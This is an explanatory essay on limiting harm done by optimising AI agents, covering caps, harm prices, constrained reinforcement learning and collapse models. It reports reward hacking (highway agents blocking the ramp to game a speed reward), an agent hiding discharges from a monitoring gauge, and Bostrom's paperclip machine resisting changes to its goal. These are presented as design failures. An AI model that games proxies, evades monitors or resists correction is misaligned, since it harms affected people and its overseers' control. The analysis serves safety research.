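# Setting Acceptable Limits on Harm for Optimising AI Agents: Planetary-Scale Measures and Their Failure as Targets

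## What it means to give an agent a goal and a limit

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal someone has given it. Many useful goals involve producing something, such as electricity, software or crops. Production usually does some damage, so a natural instruction for such an agent is "produce as much as you can without doing unacceptable harm". Several fields are relevant to whether that instruction can work. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Environmental economists and risk regulators have long experience of setting limits on industry, and Earth system scientists have tried to estimate how much disturbance the planet can take.

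The instruction sounds complete because people fill in what it leaves out. A plant manager who hears it from a director knows roughly which harms the director has in mind, which of them the law covers, and when to call and ask. An AI agent has to get that knowledge from somewhere. If a designer gives the instruction to an agent built on a language model, the agent will act on some reading of "unacceptable" that the designer didn't choose. If the agent is an optimiser, a system that searches for the plan with the best score, somebody has to turn both the goal and the limit into quantities before it can score any plans.

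### Output as the only goal

An agent's objective is the quantity it tries to maximise. The simplest objective for a producing agent is output alone. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, showed what is wrong with this objective by imagining a superintelligence, a machine that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Its well-meaning designers have mistakenly made manufacturing paperclips its top goal. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to change its goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips.

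The machine in Bostrom's story works as designed and has no malice. Forests and people add nothing to its count of paperclips, but the matter in them could. The story assumes almost unlimited ability, so it is a poor forecast for any particular factory. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most recorded cases of agents exploiting a faulty objective have been benign, but they also prove that catastrophe follows under certain conditions once the agent is capable enough. Bostrom's story does show that when an objective counts only output, any loss of anything else is worth accepting for one more paperclip, and there is no amount of output at which to stop.

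A limit on harm is meant to repair both faults. It makes something besides output count, and it can supply a stopping point. But the agent still maximises output within the limit, and it still stands to lose output if people later tighten the limit. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, draw a more radical lesson from the paperclip case. They want to replace optimising with "satisficing", which means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any one goal to the extreme.

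### A fertiliser plant with a tolerance of 25

Suppose an agent manages the production of nitrogen fertiliser. Crops take up part of the nitrogen, and much of the rest ends up in rivers and lakes, where it feeds algae. Let output be y units a year and let harm be h = y²/100. The tolerance, the amount of harm people judge acceptable, is 25. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

Because the formula squares output, each extra unit does more harm than the one before. The tenth unit adds 0.19 to the harm and the fiftieth adds 0.99. If the plant can make at most 200 units a year and the agent's only objective is output, the agent makes 200 units and the harm is 400, sixteen times the tolerance. If the agent must also keep h at or below 25, it makes 50 units, because 50²/100 = 25.

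The agent makes exactly 50. A cautious human manager might settle for 45 in case the formula is a little off, but the objective doesn't reward a margin, so the agent leaves none unless the designer writes one into the limit.

### How the agent chooses

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation. "When heavy rain is on the way, halve production" could be one line of the plant's policy. A reward is the number that the designer's scoring scheme gives to a result. In reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error from such numbers, the usual description is that the agent maximises its expected total reward. The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Marklund and colleagues write the agent's choice as picking the policy π that makes this sum largest:

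Σ P(o | π) × r(o)

Here o ranges over all possible outcomes, P(o | π) is the probability of outcome o if the agent follows policy π, and r(o) is the reward for that outcome. Suppose one policy yields 50 units of fertiliser for certain, while another has a 90% chance of yielding 60 and a 10% chance of yielding nothing because the plant breaks down. The second policy has an expected output of 54, so an agent that maximises expected output chooses it.

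In that sum, the reward depends only on the outcome. Marklund and colleagues call such rewards consequentialist and contrast them with rewards based on the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate what people do. Rewarding outcomes is attractive because a designer can reward a result, such as a cure for cancer, without knowing how to achieve it. The drawback is that the reward doesn't rule out even objectionable methods unless they affect a part of the outcome that the designer thought to score.

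Real systems fit this picture imperfectly. The computer scientists Russell and Norvig call it the Standard Model, in which programmers set the objective and the agent seeks the best expected result. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) objects that the model requires a perfect specification, which nobody can write for a task as messy as driving a car. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training a system on an objective doesn't guarantee that the system will satisfy it, however well the objective is written. Both objections seem right. It still makes sense to begin with an agent that does pursue its stated objective, because if a limit fails even there, we have little reason to expect it to work on an agent whose real aims are uncertain.

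### Five choices for the designer

The fertiliser problem looks fully specified only because y, h and 25 were given. For a real plant, the designer has to make five choices to define their equivalents.

1. How to measure output. Tonnes leaving the gate are easy to count, but nobody wants fertiliser for its own sake. An agent that maximises tonnes scores just as well when farmers spread the product on fields already full of nitrogen. Larger models have the same trouble. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a simplified world model with a minimum economic output of $40 trillion a year, which was world GDP in 2000, and Kittel and colleagues, who supplied the figure, concede that it is rough because GDP is a flawed measure of wealth.

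2. How to measure harm. The designer needs a harm indicator, a measurable quantity that stands for the damage. Nitrate at a river gauge would do, or the total nitrogen leaving the plant and the fields, or the area of water downstream with too little oxygen for fish. These can disagree, and a yearly figure can look steady while nitrogen builds up in a lake.

3. What form to give the limit. A cap holds total harm at or below 25. A harm price subtracts something from the objective for each unit of harm, and an intensity limit restricts harm per unit of output. O'Neill and colleagues recommend both caps on resource use and environmental taxes, which work as harm prices. With suitable numbers all three forms bring the fertiliser agent to 50 units, but they come apart when costs or technology change.

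4. How much harm to tolerate. Measurement can show what 25 units do to a river, but somebody still has to judge whether that is acceptable. The designer must also say what the number applies to. A plan with a 90% chance of 20 units of harm and a 10% chance of 70 has an expected harm of exactly 25. It satisfies a tolerance for average harm and, one year in ten, badly breaks a tolerance for actual harm.

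5. What part of a global tolerance belongs to this agent. Suppose ten such plants share the river and the harm depends on their combined output. If each makes 50 units, the total is 500 and the harm is 2,500, a hundred times the tolerance, while each agent computes a harm of 25 from its own output. At world scale the designer might start from a planetary boundary, a proposed global limit on one process that keeps the Earth system stable. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has already crossed seven of the nine, which makes it hard to say what share a new plant could claim.

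Better instruments help with the two measurements but don't settle the tolerance or the share, which are largely questions of who has to accept which harms.

### Proxies under pressure

A proxy is a measure that stands in for what people want or fear. Nitrate at the gauge is a proxy for damage to the river, and tonnes of fertiliser are a proxy for food. Designers use proxies because the real thing is hard to measure or write down. In the standard terms, given in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a reward is misspecified to the extent that it departs from the designer's actual preferences, and an agent that gains high reward by exploiting the difference is reward hacking.

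A proxy that has worked for years can fail when a stronger agent starts to optimise for it. Optimisation pressure is how hard an agent searches for plans that score well on its objective. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied something close to this, the range of policies an agent can effectively search, mainly by training larger and smaller neural networks on the same task. In one of their simulations, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true aim was a short commute with smooth driving, but the reward used average speed in place of commuting time. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the main road didn't have to slow down, but it also made the average commute longer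 because the cars on the ramp were stuck. The smaller networks were safer here only because they hadn't found this higher-scoring plan.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people or machines use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that any regular statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, according to *Goodhart's Law*, FORRT's glossary entry for researchers. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells a standard example from colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing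 Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they expect it to matter more as AI increases the power available to optimise. The severity varies, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage.

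### A wrong number, a wrong indicator and a missing harm

A limit can set the wrong number, use the wrong indicator or cover the wrong list of harms. It helps to distinguish these mistakes because some become much worse as the agent becomes more capable, while setting the wrong number becomes hardly any worse.

Suppose first that the indicator is sound but the designer has set the cap at 25 units of harm when the river can bear only 16. The agent makes 50 units instead of 40, and the harm is 9 too high. That may be serious, particularly if the river has a breaking point somewhere between 16 and 25. But a cleverer agent under the same cap would also stop at 25, and the designer can fix the problem by changing the number.

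Now suppose the cap is set at the right number but applied to the wrong indicator. It limits the reading at one gauge, and the agent can time or route its discharges so that the gauge misses a share s of the harm. The gauge then reads (1 − s) × y²/100, so the agent can raise output to 50/√(1 − s) before the reading reaches 25.

| Share of harm the gauge misses | Output | Gauge reading | True harm |
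|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Three quarters | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Fifteen sixteenths | 200 | 25 | 400 |

In the last row, the plant is back at full capacity and does as much harm as it would with no limit, while the gauge shows perfect compliance. The better the agent is at finding discharges the gauge misses, the further down the table the plant ends up. Lowering the cap would reduce the harm at any given s, but it would also increase the reward for finding more of these discharges.

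A limit can leave out a harm even when every reading is correct. Suppose the limit covers only nitrogen in the river, and the plant can install a treatment that halves the river harm from any given output but emits nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. The river harm is now y²/200, and the agent can make about 71 units before it reaches 25. The river is no worse off than before, but nitrous oxide emissions rise because of the limit. Without the limit, the agent would gain nothing by running the treatment. More accurate gauges wouldn't help. Somebody has to notice that the gas matters and add it to the harms the limit covers.

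Experiments by Pan and colleagues give some support to treating these errors separately. They built nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks and checked whether the true reward fell as agents became more capable. The true reward fell in one of the four cases where the faulty reward had the right ingredients in the wrong proportions, in three of the four where it used a different quantity to stand for the same concept, and in the one case where it measured the right thing over too small an area. Their classes only roughly match the ones here. For example, their second group includes a reward that ignored the political damage from COVID restrictions, which is a missing harm by the definitions above.

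Nine cases are also too few to show that wrong numbers are safe. The wrong proportions in those rewards acted like penalties for harm that were set too low, and a penalty, unlike a cap, sets no level of harm at which the agent must stop. In the Atari game Riverraid, a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement did no damage as the networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true score rose and then fell.

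## Prices, caps, ratios and other forms of limit

The fertiliser agent stops at 50 units because its designer capped total harm at 25. A harm price or an intensity limit can hold it to the same output, but the three kinds of limit have different effects once the agent finds a cleaner process or harm depends on chance.

With y for output and h for harm, the main forms are:

| Form | Instruction to the agent |
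|---|---|
| Harm price | Maximise y − λh |
| Cap | Maximise y subject to h ≤ d |
| Intensity limit | Maximise y subject to h/y ≤ k |
| Chance constraint | Maximise expected y subject to P(h > d) ≤ ε |
| CVaR limit | Maximise expected y subject to CVaR(h) ≤ d |
| Absolute priority | Choose the plan with the least harm, and let y decide only between plans that tie |

The harm price λ is the number of units of output that one unit of harm cancels. In the chance constraint, ε is the highest acceptable probability of exceeding d. CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of years. How people should choose λ or d is a separate question.

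When the agent knows exactly how much harm each plan will do, the chance constraint and the CVaR limit reduce to the cap. The first three forms then agree on the original plant, where h = y²/100. At a price of λ = 1, the agent maximises y − y²/100. One more unit adds 1 to the output and about 2y/100 to the harm, and these balance at y = 50. An intensity limit of k = 0.5 requires y/100 ≤ 0.5, which also gives 50. Even here, absolute priority gives a different answer of y = 0, because making anything does some harm.

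### When the agent learns to pollute less

Suppose the agent discovers a process that halves the harm from any given output, so that h = y²/200. Under the cap, it raises output until y²/200 = 25, at about 71 units. Under the price, it maximises y − y²/200 by producing 100 units. The intensity limit becomes y/200 ≤ 0.5, which also allows 100 units. The table also shows a second halving.

| Harm formula | Output under the cap | Harm under the cap | Output under the price or intensity limit | Harm under the price or intensity limit |
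|---|---|---|---|---|
| y²/100 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| y²/200 | 71 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| y²/400 | 100 | 25 | 200 | 100 |

Total harm under the price or the intensity limit doubles each time the process gets twice as clean. In the last row the plant is at its full capacity of 200 units, so further improvements would reduce the harm, but an agent that could build more plants would not be limited by that capacity.

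In this example, the gauge is accurate, and the agent reports its harm correctly and pays for all of it. But the cleaner process yields more fertiliser for each extra unit of harm. At a harm of 25, one more unit of harm yielded one more unit of fertiliser on the old process, and it yields 1.41 units on the new one. At a price of 1, the agent therefore keeps accepting more harm until the total reaches 50.

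Whether that is a failure depends on what λ was meant to represent. If people would accept one unit of harm for one unit of fertiliser, the price gives the better result, with a net value of 100 − 50 = 50, against about 71 − 25 = 46 under the cap. If the designer chose λ = 1 only because it happened to hold the old plant's harm to 25, the price has failed, because it now allows 50.

The price and the intensity limit match in this table only because harm grows with the square of output. The price limits output according to the harm done by the last unit, while the intensity limit uses the average harm per unit, and with a squared formula the last unit's harm is always twice the average. If harm is instead h = 0.75y, the two no longer match. At a price of 1, every unit is worth making, so the agent makes 200 units and does 150 units of harm. The intensity limit of 0.5 forbids production altogether,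 and the cap allows 33 units.

These limits also respond differently to the value of output. If the objective is revenue and the selling price of fertiliser doubles, an agent on the original plant that pays a harm price of 1 maximises 2y − y²/100. It makes 100 units and does 100 units of harm. Under the cap or the intensity limit, it still makes 50 units.

An agent can meet an intensity limit by adding clean output instead of reducing harm. If the original plant also makes 50 units of a harmless product, and the designer counts them as output, the limit of 0.5 lets fertiliser rise to about 81 units and harm to about 65.

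### When a price and a cap choose the same policy

The plant so far makes one decision a year. Agents usually act in steps, and each action changes what they can do next. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process, which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a second running count, usually called cost. In this setting the cost is harm. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as finding the policy π that solves

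maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the expected total reward and J_C(π) the expected total cost. Both totals weight a reward or cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Discounting is mathematically convenient, but it gives less weight to slow harms. With γ = 0.95 and one step a year, damage fifty years away counts for about 8% as much as the same damage today.

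The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the cap into a price. The Lagrangian combines the two counts in a single score:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the λd part is a constant, so the agent faces an ordinary problem in which each unit of cost subtracts λ from the reward. Training then alternates between improving the policy and correcting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

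η sets how fast the price moves. The price rises while the agent exceeds the cap and falls when the agent is well below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation". When the fertiliser agent halves its harm per unit, this procedure would raise λ from 1 to about 1.41, and the agent would make 71 units, the same as under the cap. In the table, harm doubled because the price stayed at 1.

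So for this plant there is always some price that reproduces the cap. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that this holds generally when the problem is convex, which here means roughly that each further unit of harm yields less output than the one before. Without convexity there may be no such price. Suppose the first discharges into a river kill most of the fish, leaving few for later ones to kill, so that h = 2.5√y. A cap of 25 allows 100 units, but the agent does best by making 200 units at any price below about 5.7 and none at any higher price. Ramirez and colleagues give a similar example, minimising cos x while keeping sin x under a limit. Any penalty below 1 leaves sin x over the limit, and any penalty above 1 sends x all the way to zero.

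If the agent may choose at random, it could make 200 units on the same river with probability 0.71 and otherwise nothing. Its expected harm would be 25 and its expected output 141, compared with the steady 100. Randomising this way removes the non-convexity from the trade-off between output and harm, which is why prices work better in constrained Markov decision processes than the lack of convexity suggests. The best Lagrangian score at any λ is never lower than the best reward possible under the cap. If the designer picks the λ that minimises this score, any remaining difference is called the duality gap. In the river example, the gap is 41 units without randomisation and zero with it.

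Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved that there is no duality gap for certain classes of problem with countably many states. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) extends the result to a general class of policies and concludes that prices and caps give the same set of best trade-offs. This holds even though the problem is not convex in the policy, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out.

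A zero gap means that the two problems have the same best value, but an agent facing the price may still not find the capped policy. At the critical price on the river, making 200 units, making nothing and every lottery between them all score the same, so the priced objective gives the agent no reason to choose the 71% lottery. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that the right fixed price must solve the capped problem the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but some capped problems can only be solved by a policy that does. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a small example in which the best capped policy takes one action with probability 2/3.

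The gap can also reopen when the agent doesn't know the probabilities that govern its world and plans for the worst values within a range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs such a case, in which the gap closes again when the range shrinks to a single value. Any agent managing a real river would have to plan without knowing these probabilities.

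Ramirez and colleagues also argue, independently of the mathematics, that caps are better for accountability. Anyone can check a cap against the measured harm, and raising it is a visible decision. Lowering a price also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They also show that it is hard to hit a target with a price. In a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%, they tried 20 penalty sizes spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the other six pushed it to 75% or higher. When they used the same 20 numbers as the speed η of a self-adjusting price, 15 hit the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked, and that a penalty suits a harm people merely want to discourage, or one with no clear threshold.

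### Misjudged costs and steep damage

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked whether a planner should control a producer by setting a price or ordering a quantity. He found no difference when the planner has complete knowledge and the usual convexity assumptions hold. The choice matters when the planner must set the price or quantity now, can't revise it quickly, and is unsure what production will cost. The designer of an AI agent is in a similar position, since the agent may find a new process long before anyone reviews its instructions.

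Weitzman wrote q for the amount of something good, such as clean air, B(q) for its benefit and C(q) for the cost of providing it. For the river, q is the harm avoided, B is the value of avoiding it, and C is the fertiliser given up. The expected advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

The planner's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of q, has variance σ². C″ is how fast that marginal cost rises. B″ is negative and measures how fast the marginal benefit falls. A positive Δ means the price is the better choice.

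Suppose the marginal cost is higher than the planner expected by an amount a. Under a price, the producer responds by providing a/C″ less. The second term of the formula is the saving from doing less when costs are high. The first term is the loss from letting q vary when people needed it to stay steady. Their sum has the same sign as C″ + B″, so a quantity limit is better when the marginal damage from harm rises more steeply than the marginal cost of avoiding it. With σ² = 1 and C″ = 1, a B″ of −0.25 gives Δ = 0.375, which favours the price, while a B″ of −4 gives Δ = −1.5, which favours the cap.

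Weitzman's examples of steep damage include the pollution level at which a river just becomes unfit for swimming. He thought prices could go disastrously wrong in more situations than quantities, because Δ falls without limit either when the benefit has a sharp kink or when marginal cost is nearly flat. The fertiliser process with h = 0.75y shows the problem with flat costs. Raising the harm price from 1.3 to 1.4 cuts the plant from 200 units to none, so a small mistake in the price causes a large mistake in the harm.

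The case for prices is stronger when many producers have unrelated costs. A single price leads those who can avoid harm cheaply to make most of the reductions, and errors about one producer partly cancel errors about another. In Weitzman's formula for many producers, this advantage shrinks as their costs become more alike. Copies of one AI agent running ten plants might well discover the same process in the same week, and the plants would then behave much like one large plant.

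The formula is an approximation for small errors, and halving the harm per unit is a large error, but the fertiliser numbers lead to the same conclusion. If every unit of harm subtracts 1 from net value, the price leaves 50 and the cap leaves 46. If each unit subtracts 1 up to 25 units and 5 beyond that, the cap still leaves 46, while a price that stays at 1 leaves 100 − 25 − 125 = −50.

Weitzman compared only these two instructions because he assumed that anything more elaborate would be too expensive to draw up and too hard to understand. That reason is weaker when the producer is software. A designer could charge 1 per unit of harm up to 25 units and 10 per unit after that. The agent with the halved harm would then stop at 71 units, as it does under the cap. The designer would still have to know the level of harm at which damage starts to rise steeply.

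### Averages, rare disasters and absolute priority

A constrained Markov decision process caps expected cost, which here means expected harm. The lottery on the river met that cap by doing 35 units of harm in most years and none in the others. The cap can also permit much larger harms if they are rare. A plan with a 99% chance of 15 units of harm each year and a 1% chance of 1,000 has an expected harm of 24.85, so a cap of 25 permits it, even though about once a century it does 40 times that much harm.

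A chance constraint that allows a 1% probability of exceeding 25 also permits this plan, and would still permit it if the disaster were a million units instead of 1,000. It limits how often the agent exceeds the tolerance, but not by how much. So if the plant has already done 26 units of harm by November, the constraint no longer limits what the agent discharges for the rest of that year.

To handle limits like this, an agent needs to keep track of the harm it has already done. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) studies a broader family of problems that limit the expected value of some function of the total. A chance constraint fits this form if the function equals 1 when the total exceeds d and 0 otherwise. The paper suggests that, for most such limits, policies based only on the current state may not be enough unless the designer adds the running total to the state.

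A CVaR limit does take the size of the disaster into account. In the plan above, the worst 5% of years are the one year in a hundred with 1,000 units of harm and the four with 15. They average 212, so a CVaR limit of 25 rules the plan out. But CVaR is still an average, so the limit allows a disaster that is rare enough. A one-in-a-million chance of a million units of harm, with no harm otherwise, has a 5% CVaR of 20, which is below the limit.

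Another option is to put harm first and never trade it for output, which is what a harm price becomes as λ grows without limit. On the original plant the agent makes 50/λ units, so it makes 5 at a price of 10, and its output approaches zero as the price rises. The rule works even worse when harm is uncertain. If it forbids any action with some probability of harm, it forbids everything, including shutting the plant down, because a tank of ammonia can leak while nobody is running the plant. If it instead requires the action with the lowest probability of harm, the agent can always do something, but output hardly ever affects its choice. It would choose an action with a 0.0010% risk over one with a 0.0011% risk even if the second would feed a country.

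The obvious fix is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, or harm below some amount. Either way, the designer must again choose an ε or a d. Absolute priority then means that no amount of output justifies exceeding that limit, which makes it equivalent to a cap.

### How well trained agents keep to a cap

Everything so far assumes that the agent finds the best policy under its limit. Trained agents only approximate that policy, and the evidence on how closely they keep to a cap comes mostly from simulated robots. In Safety Gymnasium, a common set of test tasks, a robot has to reach goals while avoiding certain areas, or run as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit. The simulator counts every violation, so the measurement is accurate.

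Spoor and colleagues trained agents on eight of these tasks, with two caps per task and three ways of setting λ, and repeated each of the 48 combinations ten times. In 18 combinations, the average cost at the end of training exceeded the cap. A fixed λ, chosen in advance to suit the cap, failed in 7 of its 16 combinations. A more elaborate controller, which responds to the size of the violation as well as its accumulated history, also failed in 7, and the simple self-adjusting λ failed in 4. Many of the failures were small, such as a cost of 25.5 against a cap of 25, but in one case the cost was 27 against a cap of 10. There were also errors in the other direction, including an agent with a cap of 25 that incurred a cost of less than 5.

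Some runs exceeded the cap even when the average met it. On one running task with a cap of 25, the mean cost was 17 but the standard deviation across runs was 28, so some runs must have gone well over the cap. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter cap than the one they want. The stricter cap would provide a safety margin, which a perfect maximiser has no reason to leave.

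Part of the problem is that the price rises only after the agent has exceeded the cap. By the time the price is high enough, the agent may be starting to become too cautious, so cost swings above and below the cap. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), one of several attempts to fix this, adds a correction that applies only while the agent is over the cap. The correction is smaller where small changes to the policy have large effects on cost, to avoid overshooting. In the paper's comparison of 12 methods on nine tasks with a cap of 25, the standard self-adjusting price exceeded the cap on four tasks and *CSPO*'s method exceeded it on none.

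Older methods did less well in the tests by Belouadah and colleagues. One of these, Constrained Policy Optimization, exceeded the cap on at least four tasks, once by a third, although *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits it with a theoretical guarantee of staying close to the cap at every update. Another, which uses a penalty that grows sharply near the cap, exceeded it on eight tasks.

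Other recent papers also report good results for their own designs. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that a better controller for the price reduces violations by up to 74%. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports meeting the cap on mean cost in all six settings. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports meeting every threshold it tested, and finds that restricting the agent to an estimated safe set often makes it too cautious to earn much reward.

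These reports probably reflect real progress, but they warrant some caution. Each group ran the rival methods itself, and Belouadah and colleagues used different settings of their main parameter for the running and navigation tasks. A system can also meet a cap on mean cost and still cause the rare disasters described above. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a system that satisfies a constraint on its training data may still violate it on new data, and that using a price instead of a cap doesn't solve this problem.

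## Optimising a system that can collapse

In the fertiliser examples, an agent that overshoots one year can make up for it the next. If it does 30 units of harm where people tolerate 25, someone tightens the limit and the river recovers. This kind of correction can fail with a tipping element, which is a system that can shift abruptly into a worse state from which return is slow or impossible. For example, a lake that has taken in too much fertiliser can fill with algae and stay that way. The self-adjusting harm price described above rises only after the agent has exceeded its cap, and by then the lake may have tipped.

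A collapse would destroy an optimiser's own future output, which may be reason enough for it to avoid one without a separate limit. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, used a model small enough to solve by hand to examine when this is true.

### Two states, two policies and three tests

Their model is a Markov decision process with a prosperous state and a degraded one. Each year the agent puts either low or high pressure on its environment. In the prosperous state, low pressure earns a reward of r_l, and the system always stays prosperous. High pressure usually earns a larger reward, r_h, but with probability δ the system collapses and the agent earns nothing that year. In the degraded state, the agent earns nothing. The system recovers with probability ρ a year under low pressure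 and never recovers under high pressure.

An agent that keeps applying high pressure after a collapse earns no further reward, so only two policies are worth comparing. The cautious policy always applies low pressure. The risky policy applies high pressure while the system is prosperous, and low pressure after a collapse until the system recovers.

Barfuss and colleagues put each policy to three tests:

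- A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from either state. Value here means expected discounted reward, scaled so that a steady reward of 1 a year is worth 1.
- It is sustainable if every state the agent eventually visits has a value of at least r_min, the lowest value people judge acceptable. This is their translation of the 1987 Brundtland report, which asked for development that meets present needs and preserves the ability to meet future ones.
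- It is safe if every state the agent eventually visits lies in the safe operating space, which here is the prosperous state alone.

Whenever δ is above zero, the risky policy sooner or later causes a collapse, so it is never safe. The cautious policy always is.

### Working out the values

For each thing that can happen this year, the agent adds the reward, weighted by 1 − γ, to the value of the state it lands in, weighted by the discount factor γ. It then averages over the probabilities. For the risky policy, with p for prosperous and d for degraded, this gives

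v(p) = (1 − δ)[(1 − γ)r_h + γv(p)] + δγv(d)

v(d) = ργv(p) + (1 − ρ)γv(d)

The second equation rearranges to v(d) = ργv(p)/(1 − (1 − ρ)γ). Substituting that into the first and cancelling a factor of 1 − γ gives

v(p) = r_h(1 − δ)(1 − (1 − ρ)γ) / (1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ)

v(d) = r_h(1 − δ)ργ / (1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ)

These match the formulas that Barfuss and colleagues derive. For the cautious policy, v(p) is r_l, and v(d) is ργr_l/(1 − (1 − ρ)γ).

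Suppose δ = 0.1, ρ = 0.2, r_l = 0.5, r_h = 1 and r_min = 0.3. The values for a farsighted and a shortsighted agent are then:

| γ | Policy | Value when prosperous | Value when degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Risky | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | Cautious | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | Risky | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | Cautious | 0.50 | 0.16 |

At γ = 0.95, the risky policy is optimal because it has the higher value in both states. It is also sustainable, since both values exceed 0.3, but it isn't safe. At γ = 0.7, the risky policy is still optimal, but the degraded state is now worth only 0.25, so the policy is neither sustainable nor safe. The cautious policy gives the degraded state an even lower value, 0.16, but it still counts as sustainable because an agent following it never returns to that state after leaving.

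The result at γ = 0.95 shows how lenient the sustainability test is. Under the risky policy, the system is degraded in a third of all years, and the agent earns nothing in those years. The degraded state passes the test because its value includes the good years expected after recovery, though these do little to help people who have to live through the bad ones. Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that their test resembles "weak sustainability", which lets gains in one respect make up for losses in another.

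### When the tests disagree

A policy can pass or fail the three tests in eight combinations, and Barfuss and colleagues found that all eight occur. Six settings, all with ρ = 0.2, r_l = 0.5 and r_h = 1, are enough to produce them.

| δ | γ | r_min | Tests the risky policy passes | Tests the cautious policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.3 | Optimal, sustainable | Sustainable, safe |
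| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Optimal | Sustainable, safe |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.3 | Sustainable | All three |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.3 | None | All three |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.7 | Optimal | Safe |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.7 | None | Optimal, safe |

In the last two rows, people demand a value of 0.7 but low pressure yields only 0.5, so no policy is both safe and sustainable. A designer who insists on both will have to lower the demand or find a better way to produce.

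To see how common each combination is, Barfuss and colleagues varied δ, ρ, γ and the two reward ratios evenly between 0 and 1. In about 45% of this space the three tests agreed, with a policy passing or failing all of them. The most common disagreement was a risky policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. The 45% doesn't estimate how often the tests agree in the real world, because sampling evenly gives a 90% yearly chance of collapse the same weight as a 1% chance.

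These conflicts persist without discounting, since all eight combinations still occur at γ = 1, when the agent cares equally about every future year. With the numbers from the first row, the risky policy then earns an average of 0.6 a year and the cautious one 0.5, so an agent with unlimited patience would let the system collapse repeatedly.

The conflict with sustainability becomes milder. At γ = 1, each policy has the same value from both states, so the optimal policy is unsustainable only when r_min is too high for both policies. The conflict with safety doesn't depend on discounting in this way. The optimiser counts a collapse as lost income, and in a system that recovers quickly, the income from high pressure can make up for the loss.

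### Collapses that last

The system in these examples recovers in about five years on average. Suppose instead that it never recovers (ρ = 0) and that the yearly chance of collapse under high pressure is 2%. At γ = 0.95, the risky policy is worth 0.71 and the cautious one 0.5, so the agent chooses high pressure. It then has an 87% chance of destroying the system within a century, after which it earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, the risky policy is worth only 0.33, so the agent chooses the cautious one. The agent's choice switches at a discount rate of roughly 2% a year, which is well within the range that economists argue over.

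Raising the risk of collapse can make the same agent behave better. If the yearly chance of collapse is 5%, the agent chooses low pressure even at γ = 0.95, but it accepts a smaller chance of an equally permanent loss.

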